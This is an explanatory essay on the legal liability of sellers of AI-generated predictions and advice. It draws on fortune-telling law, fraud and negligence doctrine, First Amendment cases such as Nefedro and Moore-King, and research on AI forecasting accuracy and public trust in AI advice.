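# Liability for AI systems that sell predictions and advice implying expertise

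## What does it mean to sell predictions or advice, and how can a seller become liable?

The law of liability for predictions and advice determines when someone who sells a forecast or a recommendation must stop, pay compensation or face punishment. Over two centuries, legislatures and courts have developed separate statutes and case law for fortune-tellers, racing tipsters, investment newsletters, doctors, lawyers and financial advisers. More recently, companies have begun to sell forecasts and recommendations written by artificial intelligence (AI) systems, mostly through chatbots. *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report for US lawmakers, defines a chatbot as a program that simulates human conversation by generating responses to a user's prompts, and dates the first ones to about 60 years ago. Chatbots have imitated experts almost from the start. *Artificial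 Professional Advice* (2019), by the law professor Claudia Haupt, describes an early one, ELIZA, which ran a script called DOCTOR that imitated a psychotherapist.

Here, a prediction is a statement about a future or unknown event that nobody can check at the time of sale. Advice is a recommendation about what a person should do, and it usually rests on a prediction. Buyers pay for both because the seller seems to know something they don't. Haupt, writing about medicine, puts this knowledge gap at the centre of the professional relationship, because patients need what doctors know to make decisions about their own health. The gap also makes it hard for buyers to judge what they are buying. In an interview with Nigel Warburton, *The best books on Prophecy* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz said that people who ask a psychic or an expert about the future often do so out of anxiety,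 and that by asking what to do they give a lot of power to someone who may have their own agenda.

So it matters how a seller comes across. Implied expertise is the impression that a prediction or an answer comes from someone or something with tested skill, whether the seller says so outright or conveys it by tone, title or design. Haupt gives an example from 2017, when HealthTap put a medical program called Dr. A.I. on Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. The press release called it an "Always-On Physician", but the disclaimer on its Amazon page said it was not a doctor. She also points to a subtler effect of design, which is that a website can list several possible causes for a symptom, while a listener who hears one spoken answer may take it for the correct one. A product has unwarranted authority when it conveys more skill than anyone can show it has.

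### The example app

Because the rules differ so much from trade to trade, it helps to apply each of them to the same hypothetical product, an app that costs $30 a month and offers three services. It sells racing tips, picks shares to fit the details users give about their savings, and answers questions about health and law. The advertising calls all three services "expert-level", and the app uses the same confident tone for all of them.

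The rest of this section applies each body of law to this hypothetical app. The example leaves open what the app's provider (the company that builds it and offers it to the public) knows about the accuracy of the tips, because several doctrines depend on that knowledge. A general-purpose chatbot answers questions on any subject and isn't sold as a tool for one profession, whereas this provider markets particular services and charges for them on the basis of expertise.

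### Three kinds of statement

Suppose the app's racing page reads, "This horse will win. Bet on it. We have a proven method." The first sentence is a prediction, the second is advice, and the third is a claim about the seller.

Nobody can show the prediction to be true or false before the race, and the result may not settle much either. If the app gave the horse a 70% chance and it lost, that proves little, because such horses should lose three times in ten. Only a long run of tips would show whether the app's stated chances match how often its horses win, which forecasters call calibration. But anyone with access to the provider's files could check on the day of the sale whether the method has a record of past results. A specific claim about that record, such as "six in ten of our picks won last season", leaves very little room to argue, while a vague word like "proven" leaves some.

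Advice such as "Bet on it" is neither true nor false, but it can still be reckless, for instance when the user has told the app that the stake is this month's rent. One can judge that before the race is run.

In practice the three overlap. Véliz argues that predictions only sound like descriptions of the world and are closer to "veiled commands". For example, someone who announces that there will soon be no jobs for computer scientists is implicitly telling students not to study computer science. If she is right, the app's prediction can implicitly tell users to bet even without the words "bet on it".

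The Georgia Court of Appeals drew much the same line in *Georgia Mobile Home Development Corp. v. Kuter* (1969). It held that a fraud claim must concern past or existing facts, and that "unfulfilled predictions" or mistaken guesses about the future are not enough. Under this rule, a tipster does not commit fraud merely by picking a losing horse.

But a prediction can also convey present facts, including what the forecaster believes. An older treatise on contracts, in its section *Promises And Predictions*, quotes a judge who said that a person's state of mind is as much a fact as the state of his digestion, though it may be very hard to prove. So a tipster who predicts that a horse will win while privately expecting it to lose has misstated a present fact. A forecast can also rest on false supporting details. Lexplug's brief of *Trenholm v. Ratcliff* describes a Texas developer who sold lots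 to a builder with assurances that a mobile home park would be removed. The Texas Supreme Court held that this was actionable fraud because the developer had tied the forecast to false statements of present fact and had made them recklessly. Opinions can convey facts too. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about company filings, Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the US Supreme Court that a reasonable investor may understand an opinion to convey facts about how the speaker formed it, as the ABA Journal reported in *Misleading corporate statements of opinion can be basis for investor suits*.

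### A forecast with a promise inside it

An instructive case began in 1963, when Esso wanted a tenant for a filling station in Southport, in north-west England. Its local manager, who had forty years in the trade, told Philip Mardon that the site would sell 200,000 gallons a year by its third year. Mardon thought 100,000 to 150,000 more realistic, but deferred to the manager's experience and took the lease. The estimate dated from 1961, when Esso expected the pumps to face a busy main street. The planning authority had since made Esso build the station back to front, with the pumps out of sight of passing traffic, and Esso had not revised the figure. In the first fifteen months the station sold 78,000 gallons (about 62,000 a year) and Mardon made a net loss of £5,800. By the time he gave up, in 1967, he had lost all his capital.

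Esso's barrister argued that the forecast was only an opinion, citing a case in which a New Zealand farmer was not bound by his statement that some land would carry 2,000 sheep. Lord Denning, who gave the leading judgment in the Court of Appeal's *Esso Petroleum Company Limited v. Philip Lionel Mardon* (1976), agreed that Esso had not guaranteed 200,000 gallons. But he found that Esso had made a narrower promise, that it had prepared the forecast with reasonable care and skill, and had broken it. The sheep case was different because nobody had ever farmed sheep on that land, so buyer and seller could guess equally well, whereas Esso knew the town's traffic and the sales of comparable stations and Mardon did not.

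Denning also found Esso liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information on which someone reasonably relies. He said the duty of care applies to anyone who "has or professes to have special knowledge or skill" and uses it to persuade another person to enter a contract. Because Esso's promise was narrow, Mardon could not claim the profits of a 200,000-gallon station, which Esso had not promised him. The Court of Appeal let him claim what the lease had cost him, including losses after September 1964, which the trial judge had excluded.

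"Professes" is the important word for the example app. On Denning's reasoning, a provider that advertises expert-level racing tips arguably promises that something like expert care went into the pick, though not that the horse will win. It is uncertain how far that reasoning would apply to the app. Mardon dealt face to face with the man who had made the estimate and put everything he had into one site, whereas a subscriber gets one automated answer among a great many. Mardon's contract was also with Esso, while the subscriber's bet is with a bookmaker, although Denning had said in an earlier case that a contract with a third person would be enough. American courts also do not have to follow English decisions.

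### Criminal, regulatory and civil liability

A seller can face criminal, regulatory or private civil liability. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, and a court can impose a fine or a jail term. In a regulatory case, a government agency can order the seller to stop, fine it or withdraw its permission to trade. In a private civil case, an injured customer sues, usually for money.

Most private suits are based on contract, where the seller has broken a promise to the buyer, or on tort. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Tort Law* ranks these two far ahead of every other kind of civil claim. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) defines a tort as an act or omission that causes legally recognised harm to persons or property. In the United States tort is largely state law, and judges made most of it case by case, so the same wrong answer from the same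 app may have different consequences in Ohio and in Oregon. A provider can also face several opponents over one act. If it invented a track record to sell its share picks, for example, it could face a prosecutor, a securities regulator and its own subscribers.

### Five points at which the law can attach

A case against a seller needs one of five possible legal grounds: a ban on the activity, a licence requirement, a duty that arises from a relationship, a falsehood in the sale, or harm from a careless or defective service.

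Where the law bans selling predictions, their quality hardly matters. New York's penal law, which the New York State Senate publishes under *Fortune telling*, makes it a misdemeanour to tell fortunes for a fee, or to claim occult powers and offer to use them to answer questions or give advice on personal matters, except in a show put on solely as entertainment. The text does not require the fortune to be wrong or the customer to lose by it. In January 2026 a state senator introduced a bill, now *Senate Bill S8682A* (2026), to repeal the offence. The first version would have let the attorney general act instead against psychics who, among other things, knowingly make false factual claims to obtain money, which would have based liability on the falsehood rather than on fortune telling itself. The amended version would only repeal the offence, and it was still in committee as of June 2026.

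A licence requirement limits an activity to people the state has approved. Haupt defends licensing as a signal, before any advice is given, that an expert's advice is reliable. A licensed doctor is also subject to professional discipline. Unlicensed practice means doing work that the law reserves for licence holders, such as medicine or law, and giving good advice is generally no excuse. Financial lawyers speak of the regulatory perimeter, the line between activities that need a regulator's authorisation and those that do not. Haupt notes that software has often escaped licensing as long as a human operator supervised it. An app that answers the public directly has no such operator.

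Some duties exist only because of the relationship between two people. A fiduciary duty, for example, is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty in another person's interest, as a doctor must for a patient. In Haupt's account, care means acting competently and diligently, and loyalty means acting in the client's interests. A provider that secretly took commissions on the shares its app recommended would breach its duty of loyalty, if it owed one, even if the shares did well. Whether a software subscription can create such a relationship is a hard question, and much of the law on investment newsletters depends on a similar one.

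A seller's claims about its own expertise matter most when liability depends on a false statement made in the sale. Fraud is, roughly, getting someone to act by deliberately lying to them. A decision on the New York State Courts site lists what a plaintiff must prove: a false statement or omission of material fact, the defendant's knowledge that it was false, the purpose of making the other person rely on it, justifiable reliance, and injury. Lawyers call the required state of mind scienter, which covers knowledge and usually recklessness. Some criminal statutes apply the idea to a single trade. Under California's *Penal Code section 337.1*, a tout is someone who knowingly uses a false representation to get another person to bet on a horse, or tries to, and asks for payment for the information. A Californian tipster who is honest about having no special knowledge does not commit that offence,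 however bad the tips. Consumer-protection agencies have an easier task than prosecutors because they can often act against a misleading claim without proving that the seller knew it was misleading. They look at substantiation, the evidence a seller must have before making a factual claim about its product, and "expert-level" seems to be such a claim.

The last way a seller can become liable is by causing harm. Negligence is liability for carelessness, and the Congressional Research Service divides it into four elements: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty, breached it, and thereby caused an injury that the law recognises. American courts have generally been less willing to hear negligence claims over purely financial losses. This matters for the example app because its racing tips can only cost people money, while its health answers can hurt them.

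Under strict liability, a person injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the seller was careless, only that a commercial seller sold the product in a defective condition and that the defect caused the injury. It is unclear whether a chatbot's answer counts as a product. The plaintiffs in *Raine*, one of several American suits over conversations with chatbots, argue that ChatGPT was defective because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. But courts have typically treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The EU's Product Liability Directive, by contrast, treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and member states have until December 2026 to write it into national law, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026). A user in France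 who was injured by a wrong health answer might then not have to prove that the provider was careless, though she would still have to prove a defect.

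## How reliable are AI predictions and advice, and how much do people trust them?

Many of these claims depend on whether a seller's apparent skill is real. Researchers have tested how accurate AI predictions and answers are and, separately, how accurate people believe they are.

### Scoring a forecaster

The usual measure for predictions is the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, because the error is always 0.5.

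Suppose the example app states 90% confidence in every tip, and 60% of the tips come true. Its error is 0.1 on the correct tips and 0.9 on the wrong ones, so its score is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. That is worse than the 0.25 anyone would get by always answering 50%, even though the app's tips are better than chance. If the app stated 60% confidence in the same tips, it would score 0.24.

Overconfident predictions also cost users money. The Kelly criterion is a rule for choosing the stake that makes a bettor's money grow fastest in the long run. At even odds, the formula in *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) comes to staking a fraction 2p − 1 of that money, where p is the chance of winning. A user who believed the app's stated 90% chance of winning would stake 80% of her money on each tip, when the true 60% chance justifies only 20%. Over a long run of bets on the same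 tips, the smaller stake makes her money grow by about 2% a bet, while the larger one shrinks it by about a quarter a bet.

### How long a record has to be

It takes about 620 picks, or twenty months at one pick a day, to distinguish fairly reliably between a tipster who is right 55% of the time and a coin-tosser who is right half the time. Over 620 picks, the coin-tosser averages 310 correct and gets more than 330 only about one time in twenty. The tipster averages 341 and gets more than 330 about four times in five. Statisticians call a test with these error rates a one-sided 5% test with 80% power.

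A bettor can do better than a coin flip and still lose money, because bookmakers build a margin into their odds. The margin was about 5.3% in the football odds that Grady and colleagues used. At that margin, a bettor on evenly matched contests has to be right about 52.7% of the time to break even, and it takes roughly 2,800 picks to tell a tipster who is right 55% of the time from one who only breaks even.

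A seller with no skill can easily manufacture a short record of correct predictions. He could write to 1,024 people before a tennis match, telling half that one player will win and half that the other will. He would then drop the 512 who got the wrong tip and do the same with the rest before the next match. After ten matches, one person would have received ten correct tips in a row, and he couldn't tell that the seller had no skill because he wouldn't know about the other 1,023 people.

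A provider could produce the same effect without meaning to. If an app gave each of 50,000 subscribers ten separate random tips on evenly matched contests, about 49 of them would see all ten turn out correct, and they would probably write glowing reviews. Consumer law expects sellers to hold evidence for an advertised record, and that evidence should therefore cover every tip the app gave to anyone.

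### AI forecasters against human ones

AI forecasting has improved quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters. The median member of the public had fallen from second on the leaderboard to 22nd in a year. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later put the gap at 0.017 and projected that AI systems would match superforecasters in November 2026.

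AI systems probably reached parity with superforecasters a few months sooner. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models.

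The comparison has two main problems. First, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated since, which it acknowledges gets less reliable with time. Second, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone, although teams beat individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the objection is fair. The institute planned to collect new human predictions in autumn 2026.

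The other problem is that AI systems can copy the price they are shown. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. Good Judgment notes that the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether anyone on the leaderboard improved on the price. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse, and none did better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 26 of 527 forecasters with no edge would pass a 5% test by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to improving on the price. A customer who pays for such a forecast may be getting little more than the market price, which anyone can look up for free.

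The forecasting platform Metaculus compares bots with up-to-date human forecasts by putting the same new questions to both, and it hides the people's forecasts from the bots. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and a team of ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. On Metaculus's scale, where 0 means the two sides did equally well, a team of the ten best bots scored −1.25, compared with −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The humans' spring lead was too small to rule out chance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the lead had almost gone by summer, when the bot team scored −0.26. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

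AI systems have also ranked near the top of open forecasting competitions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that humans took the top two places in the spring Metaculus Cup and an AI system from the startup Preseen came third. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reported that in August a bot led the summer cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, but a year earlier he wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

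So selling AI forecasts is no longer reason enough to dismiss a provider. But the strong results come from particular systems, mostly ones that specialists built for forecasting. Metaculus also entered its own bots, which ran ordinary commercial models with a standard prompt and a news feed, and none of them reached the top ten in spring. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimated in November that general models were about six months behind the specialised ones and would match top human forecasters by the end of the year. If the example app is an ordinary chatbot with a confident tone, Cassi's record is not evidence that the app is reliable.

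How a provider tests its system also matters. Some papers that report AI beating superforecasters used questions whose answers were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* explains that Metaculus distrusts such results because information about the outcome often leaks into the test.

### Betting and share picks

Forecasting well and making money from it are different skills. Grady and colleagues put AI models through a simulation of the 2023–24 English Premier League season. The models had historical results, player statistics and real bookmakers' odds, and could write their own prediction software. They had to bet at least once per matchday, but could stake as little as a penny. Every model lost money on average over five attempts. The best, GPT-5.4, lost 8%, and only three of 25 runs ended in profit. Giving one model more than 30 research papers on betting did not help.

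The simulation also tested the models on past events, but any leaked results would have helped them, and they still lost. Newer models might do better, but the test shows how hard it would be for the app's racing page to help bettors profit. A bettor profits only if their estimates are more accurate than the odds by enough to cover the bookmaker's margin.

Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test that compared an AI system's predictions of US interest-rate decisions with the market's. The AI only matched the market, and its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices.

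### Advice on money, health and law

Advice is harder to score than a forecast because often no single event shows whether it was right. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for advice on saving and investing. They put such requests to GPT-5.2 and, to evaluate the answers, simulated what would happen to people who followed them for life.

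Following the advice would move most people closer to what standard economic theory recommends. Almost everyone would have more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, and almost everyone would own stocks, mainly through diversified funds. The advice was weaker on detail. It relied on round numbers, and it recommended sharp spending cuts after a job loss even to people with enough savings to avoid them. It also recommended a higher share of stocks to men than to women. About a third of that difference remained when the researchers changed only the stated gender in otherwise identical requests.

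The researchers judged the advice against theory and did not run human advisers through the same simulation. They cite evidence, though, that human advice is often expensive and can be poor or affected by conflicts of interest. One finding is awkward for the example app, because a general chatbot already steers people towards diversified funds and away from the individual share picks that the app sells.

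Fitting advice to a user can also make it look more precise than it is. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, gave seven models 800 real household profiles and changed only the answer to a question about willingness to take risks. That answer affected the models' recommended allocations about as strongly as it did when the researchers told them it was very reliable. But in a US survey that asked the question twice, two years apart, 41% of households changed their answer. A subscriber could therefore get noticeably different share picks this year and next without her circumstances really changing.

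The evidence here on health and law is more limited and older. In September 2025 the British consumer group Which? put 40 questions on money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools and had its experts mark the answers. In Which?'s *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*, overall scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity. Meta AI advised against vaping as a way to quit smoking, contrary to National Health Service recommendations. Gemini suggested withholding money from a builder over bad work, which could put the customer in breach of contract. ChatGPT and Copilot both failed to notice that a question gave the annual allowance for tax-free savings as £25,000 instead of £20,000.

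In 2026, Which? tested the free versions of five AI tools on 15 money questions. Accuracy scores ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. The tools did well on simple questions, such as how equity release works, but ChatGPT invented a savings product. Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample, and OpenAI got different results with ChatGPT's search tool switched on. Perplexity came joint last in this test but first in another, which suggests that the rankings mean little.

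These percentages are marks out of a maximum, so 58% for accuracy does not mean that 42% of the answers were wrong. In the Which? tests, popular tools made confident mistakes on everyday questions, which is enough to make "expert-level" a risky slogan. But Which? didn't mark a doctor, a solicitor or a financial adviser on the same questions, so its tests don't show how the tools compare with professionals.

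### What makes advice sound expert

An expert's manner is easy to imitate. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) showed 285 American adults financial advice written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or an online forum, with the same facts, figures and recommendation in each style. Some participants saw a correct label for the source, some a wrong one and some none.

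Style affected people's judgments of the advice more than the label did, and people preferred the planner's style even without a label. The researchers had written the planner's version by hand from the AI version, so the preferred style carried no extra expertise. The experiment measured people's preferences and what they said they would do. It did not test whether they could tell who wrote the advice, or record what they actually did. Still, it supports the idea that a product can convey expertise by tone alone, without claiming a qualification.

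People may also believe a prediction because it comes from an AI. Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, gave 238 people invented predictions about their own investing behaviour, supposedly from AI, astrology or personality psychology. On a seven-point scale, people rated the AI predictions 0.66 points more valid than the astrological ones, and about as valid as those from personality psychology. People who believed the astrological predictions tended to believe the AI ones too, even after the researchers adjusted for factors such as gullibility and attitudes to AI. This may be partly because some people rate everything highly. More analytical thinkers were not significantly more sceptical of the AI predictions.

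People who received negative predictions also rated them 1.19 points less valid than people who received positive ones, a bigger effect than the difference between AI and astrology. A provider that wants renewals therefore has a reason to let its app flatter users, whether or not that makes the predictions more accurate.

### How much people trust AI advice

In a survey of 4,189 British adults that accompanied the 2025 Which? test, 19% said they always or often relied on AI for medical advice, 17% for financial advice and 12% for legal advice. Among those who used AI to search for information, 47% trusted the results to a great or reasonable extent, as did 65% of frequent users.

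In July 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services, surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering buying some. According to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, 56% trusted AI tools, compared with 47% for television and radio, 46% for the press and 29% for social media influencers. Although 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information, 38% thought it was fine to base an investment decision on AI output alone.

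Among respondents, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, but the FCA does not regulate general-purpose chatbots. And 32% wrongly expected compensation from an official scheme or the financial ombudsman if AI advice went wrong. The Mills Review, which the FCA commissioned, has so far only discussed that possibility.

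## Why did the law punish fortune-tellers, and what is left of those rules?

Lawmakers in England and America made it a crime to sell doubtful predictions long before anyone could measure a forecaster's accuracy, and fraud was only one of their worries. *Disorderly Persons* (2025), a history of these laws in the magazine *Distillations*, starts in 1530, when Henry VIII issued two laws against vagrants. In one, the crown complained of "outlandish people calling themselves Egyptians", a label for the Romani and others who lived on the road. The other targeted idle people who claimed skill in palmistry or another "crafty science" and offered to tell people their destinies. About ten years later, Henry made it a felony to use sorcery to find treasure, hurt someone or provoke "unlawful love".

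By the eighteenth century fewer people believed in witches, and Parliament no longer thought anyone had the dangerous powers that earlier laws had punished. The Witchcraft Act 1735 therefore ended prosecutions for witchcraft and instead punished people for claiming such powers. Anyone who pretended to practise witchcraft, or who undertook to tell fortunes, faced a year in prison and four turns in the pillory. The Vagrancy Act 1824 then classed people "pretending or professing to tell fortunes" as rogues and vagabonds, whom magistrates could send to hard labour for up to three months.

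American states borrowed heavily from these statutes, as Corcos (2017), a law professor, shows in *The Scrying Game*. A New Jersey law of 1799 classed anyone who claimed skill in palmistry, or pretended to tell fortunes, as a "disorderly person", along with paupers who came back to a town that had removed them. Pennsylvania followed in 1861 with a law that set a prison term of fifteen days to two years for a first offence. Part of the hostility in Pennsylvania was towards Spiritualism, a new religious movement whose followers believed they could talk to the dead. According to Stewart, in *Is an end to Pa.’s 163-year ban on fortune telling*, some legislators tried to confine the law to Philadelphia, where the First Association of Spiritualists was based. Corcos points out that mainstream clergy needed no exemption from such laws, because nobody considered a Protestant minister a fortune-teller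 for speaking about the future.

Pennsylvania's current version, from 1972, makes it a misdemeanour to pretend, "for gain or lucre", to predict future events by cards, by "the inspection of the head or hands of any person", by the stars "or in any other manner". The writer in Distillations compares a visit to a tarot reader, who made no predictions, with a visit to a dermatologist, who inspected the writer's head, warned that a mole might be dangerous and charged for the visit. The dermatologist's conduct fits the words of the statute much better. The writer concludes that these laws have always targeted a type of person, and that people accept the dermatologist's authority because he looks the part. That seems right as a reading of the early statutes, although some fortune-tellers did rob their customers. It also suggests that a ban of this kind is a poor tool against unwarranted authority,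 because it caught people who looked disreputable, and a product that conveys more skill than it has usually looks respectable.

### What "pretending" let a court assume

To prove fraud, a prosecutor normally has to show that the seller lied. The word "pretending" made this much easier, because judges assumed that nobody can foretell the future. In the English case *Penny v Hanson* (1887), Mr Justice Denman reasoned that no sane man of his day believed that anyone could read a person's fortune from the stars, so the accused astrologer must have meant to deceive.

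That premise left little room for a defence. In *Davis v. State* (1928), the Ohio Supreme Court defined a fortune-teller as someone who pretends to "a knowledge of futurity" and foretells the events of a person's life. The definition applied whether or not the fortune came true or the teller believed it, and one customer was enough. The defendant relied on freedom of speech, but the court held that this freedom does not stop a state from protecting public safety and morals. The First Amendment Encyclopedia quotes the court's remark that "liberty of speech is not license to speak anything that one pleases". The defendant also belonged to a religious society whose beliefs included the predictions. The court rejected that defence too, following an 1879 ruling in which the US Supreme Court refused to accept religious belief as an excuse for polygamy.

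Judges in Pennsylvania were more lenient toward religion. In *Commonwealth v. Blair* (1927), the state's Superior Court threw out the conviction of a minister who claimed to heal by prayer. It said it could not tell whether he was sincere, and that there are "pretenders in every form of religion". The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania discusses the case at length in *Rios v. Martin* (2025). Eight years after *Blair*, the Superior Court upheld the conviction of a fortune-teller who had told a sick young woman that her sweetheart's mother had put a spell on her, and had charged $32 to lift it. Another customer had paid $100. The judges praised the statute for protecting the "ignorant, superstitious, and credulous". The fortune-teller's conduct would have been fraud under any law, so the case left open whether someone who deceived nobody could also be guilty.

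### When courts began to treat fortunes as speech

In *Spiritual Psychic Science Church v. City of Azusa* (1985), the California Supreme Court rejected the old premise that all fortune-telling is fraud. It wrote that people who believe they can see the future and tell others so "are not acting fraudulently", because they are communicating opinions, "however dubious", which the constitution protects. The Court of Appeals of Maryland quoted this passage in *Nefedro v. Montgomery County* (2010).

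In *Argello v. City of Lincoln* (1998), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down a ban on fortune-telling in Lincoln, Nebraska. The city had defended the ban as a measure against fraud, but it applied whether or not fortune-tellers knew their statements were false. The judges wrote that people may believe in prophets, just as they may believe in magic or a flat earth.

In *Argello*, the Eighth Circuit also held that a fortune does not become commercial speech when a customer pays for it. Commercial speech is, roughly, speech that proposes a sale, and American courts give it less protection. An advertisement proposes a transaction, whereas the fortune "is the transaction". This distinction matters well beyond tarot, because the Constitution strongly protects what a seller predicts but gives much less protection to what the seller says to get the customer to pay.

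### A ban on payment in Maryland

Nick Nefedro ran fortune-telling businesses in several parts of the country and wanted to open one in Montgomery County, Maryland. A county ordinance made it an offence to take money for predicting the future, or pretending to, with cards, palm reading or "any other scheme, practice or device". Read literally, it covered people who really could forecast as well as those who only pretended. Nefedro sued, lost in the trial court, and won six to one in the state's highest court.

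The county first argued that its ordinance did not restrict speech, because anyone could still tell fortunes for free and the ban covered only the payment, which is conduct. The court rejected this argument, relying on two earlier US Supreme Court cases. In one, the justices had refused to let Congress ban federal employees from taking fees for speeches and articles, because people who cannot be paid will say less. The other concerned New York's "Son of Sam" law, which took criminals' earnings from books about their crimes. The justices held that a financial burden placed on speech because of its content is presumptively unconstitutional. Montgomery County's ordinance likewise singled out one subject, the future, and banned people from earning money by talking about it.

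The county then argued that all fortune-telling is "inherently fraudulent" and that the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech, does not protect fraud. The court agreed that fraud is not protected, but found nothing in the record to show that fortune-tellers always deceive their customers. Some lawyers and journalists lie too, it said, and a fortune-teller, like a magician or a horoscope writer, can give people entertainment or some other benefit without fooling them. The judges also refused to defer to the county's own finding that the trade was deceptive, because a legislature could then ban any speech by first declaring it "inherently deceptive".

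Judge Glenn Harrell dissented. He cited decisions from 1908 to 2002 that treated fortune-telling as fraudulent, including one from Arkansas holding that lawmakers may ban the business because they believe nobody can foretell the future. He also rejected the comparison with lawyers and journalists, because they can do their jobs honestly and nobody can honestly sell a power that does not exist. He relied on a federal judge who had upheld nearly identical Maryland bans in 2002. That judge had written that a seller's sincerity "does not turn a worthless product or service into a valuable one", and had compared fortunes to a bogus cancer cure, which is illegal to sell even if the seller believes in it.

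Harrell's argument is serious, and the majority did not really answer the part about cures. It didn't have to, because the county could defend a total ban only if every paid reading was a fraud, and a customer who pays for an amusing half-hour with a deck of cards gets what she paid for. His argument has more force for customers who believe the readings. The comparison with cures works best where the seller promises a testable result. In such cases, consumer law requires evidence, whatever the seller believes.

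The ordinance restricted fully protected speech because of its content, so the court applied strict scrutiny, a constitutional test that few speech restrictions survive. Montgomery County had to show that its ban was the least restrictive effective way to fight fraud. But the county already had an ordinance against deceptive trade practices, and Maryland had general fraud laws. The county argued that prosecuting fraud afterwards is less efficient than banning the whole trade, which the court called "a grave misunderstanding of the First Amendment".

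In practice, *Nefedro* means that a government in Maryland must identify a lie before it acts against someone who sells forecasts of any kind, and it cannot treat the sale itself as the lie.

### A licence for Psychic Sophie

Three years later another court agreed with the Maryland judges about deception but ruled against the fortune-teller. Patricia Moore-King offered tarot readings and spiritual counselling as "Psychic Sophie" in Chesterfield County, Virginia, in a building she shared with clinical psychologists and licensed counsellors. According to the Fourth Circuit's opinion in *Moore–King v. Cnty. of Chesterfield* (2013), the county allowed fortune-telling but required a permit from the chief of police, who took applicants' fingerprints and checked their criminal records. The county also charged fortune-tellers a $300 licence tax and restricted where they could work. Moore-King sued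 after receiving a bill for $343.75, including a late-payment penalty and interest.

The trial judge called Psychic Sophie's predictions "quintessential deception" and gave them no First Amendment protection. On appeal, according to Courthouse News, the county argued that all predictive speech is inherently deceptive. That argument would cover far more than tarot, and the Book of Revelation came up at the hearing. *The Tale of Psychic Sophie, Part II* (Law and Religion Forum, 2012) suggested that a prediction cannot be inherently deceptive because it turns out true or false only on the appointed day. The Fourth Circuit also rejected the county's claim and held that her readings had some First Amendment protection.

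The court nevertheless upheld the rules, using a doctrine of professional speech. Municipal Minute (2013), a local-government law blog, explains that this doctrine allowed a government to apply general licensing rules to people whose services consist of speech. On this view, a fortune-teller is like a lawyer or a counsellor, who also sells advice to individual clients and needs a licence. In 2018 the US Supreme Court declined to treat professional speech as a separate category, which weakens this reasoning.

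Chesterfield's permit was never closely comparable to a professional licence. Haupt argues that a professional licence is supposed to signal reliable advice, but the permit showed only that the police had found no serious conviction in the past ten years. A customer who saw it on the wall could easily have thought it meant more.

### What is still on the books

American rules now vary by state and city. *Serpent's Key Owner Challenges Pennsylvania's Fortune-Telling Ban* (2026), an article on the Pagan news site The Wild Hunt, reports that Oklahoma still bans charging for fortunes statewide. San Francisco, which cannot ban the trade after the California rulings, issues police permits instead. Several cities, including Norfolk, Virginia, and Petoskey, Michigan, have repealed or substantially revised their restrictions. In Hattiesburg, Mississippi, a federal judge ordered the city to stop enforcing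 its ban after a couple had closed their psychic business. The council repealed the ban and paid the couple $7,500, according to Claims Journal (2012).

New York's exception for pure entertainment covers many of the customers the Maryland judges had in mind, those who know the fortune-telling is a performance. It does not protect a sincere astrologer whose clients believe the predictions, so a challenge like Nefedro's might still succeed in New York.

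The current test of these laws is a lawsuit in Pennsylvania. In October 2023 the police chief of Hanover, a small town in the south of the state, visited a shop called the Serpent's Key after a local publication mentioned its tarot readings. The owner, Beck Ravenswood, says the chief threatened to arrest them if anyone reported a paid reading. The chief says he only wanted to inform them of the law. Signs in the shop said that readings were for entertainment and were not professional advice. Ravenswood sued the borough and the chief in August 2024 under the name Rios, and the state's attorney general joined the case to defend the statute.

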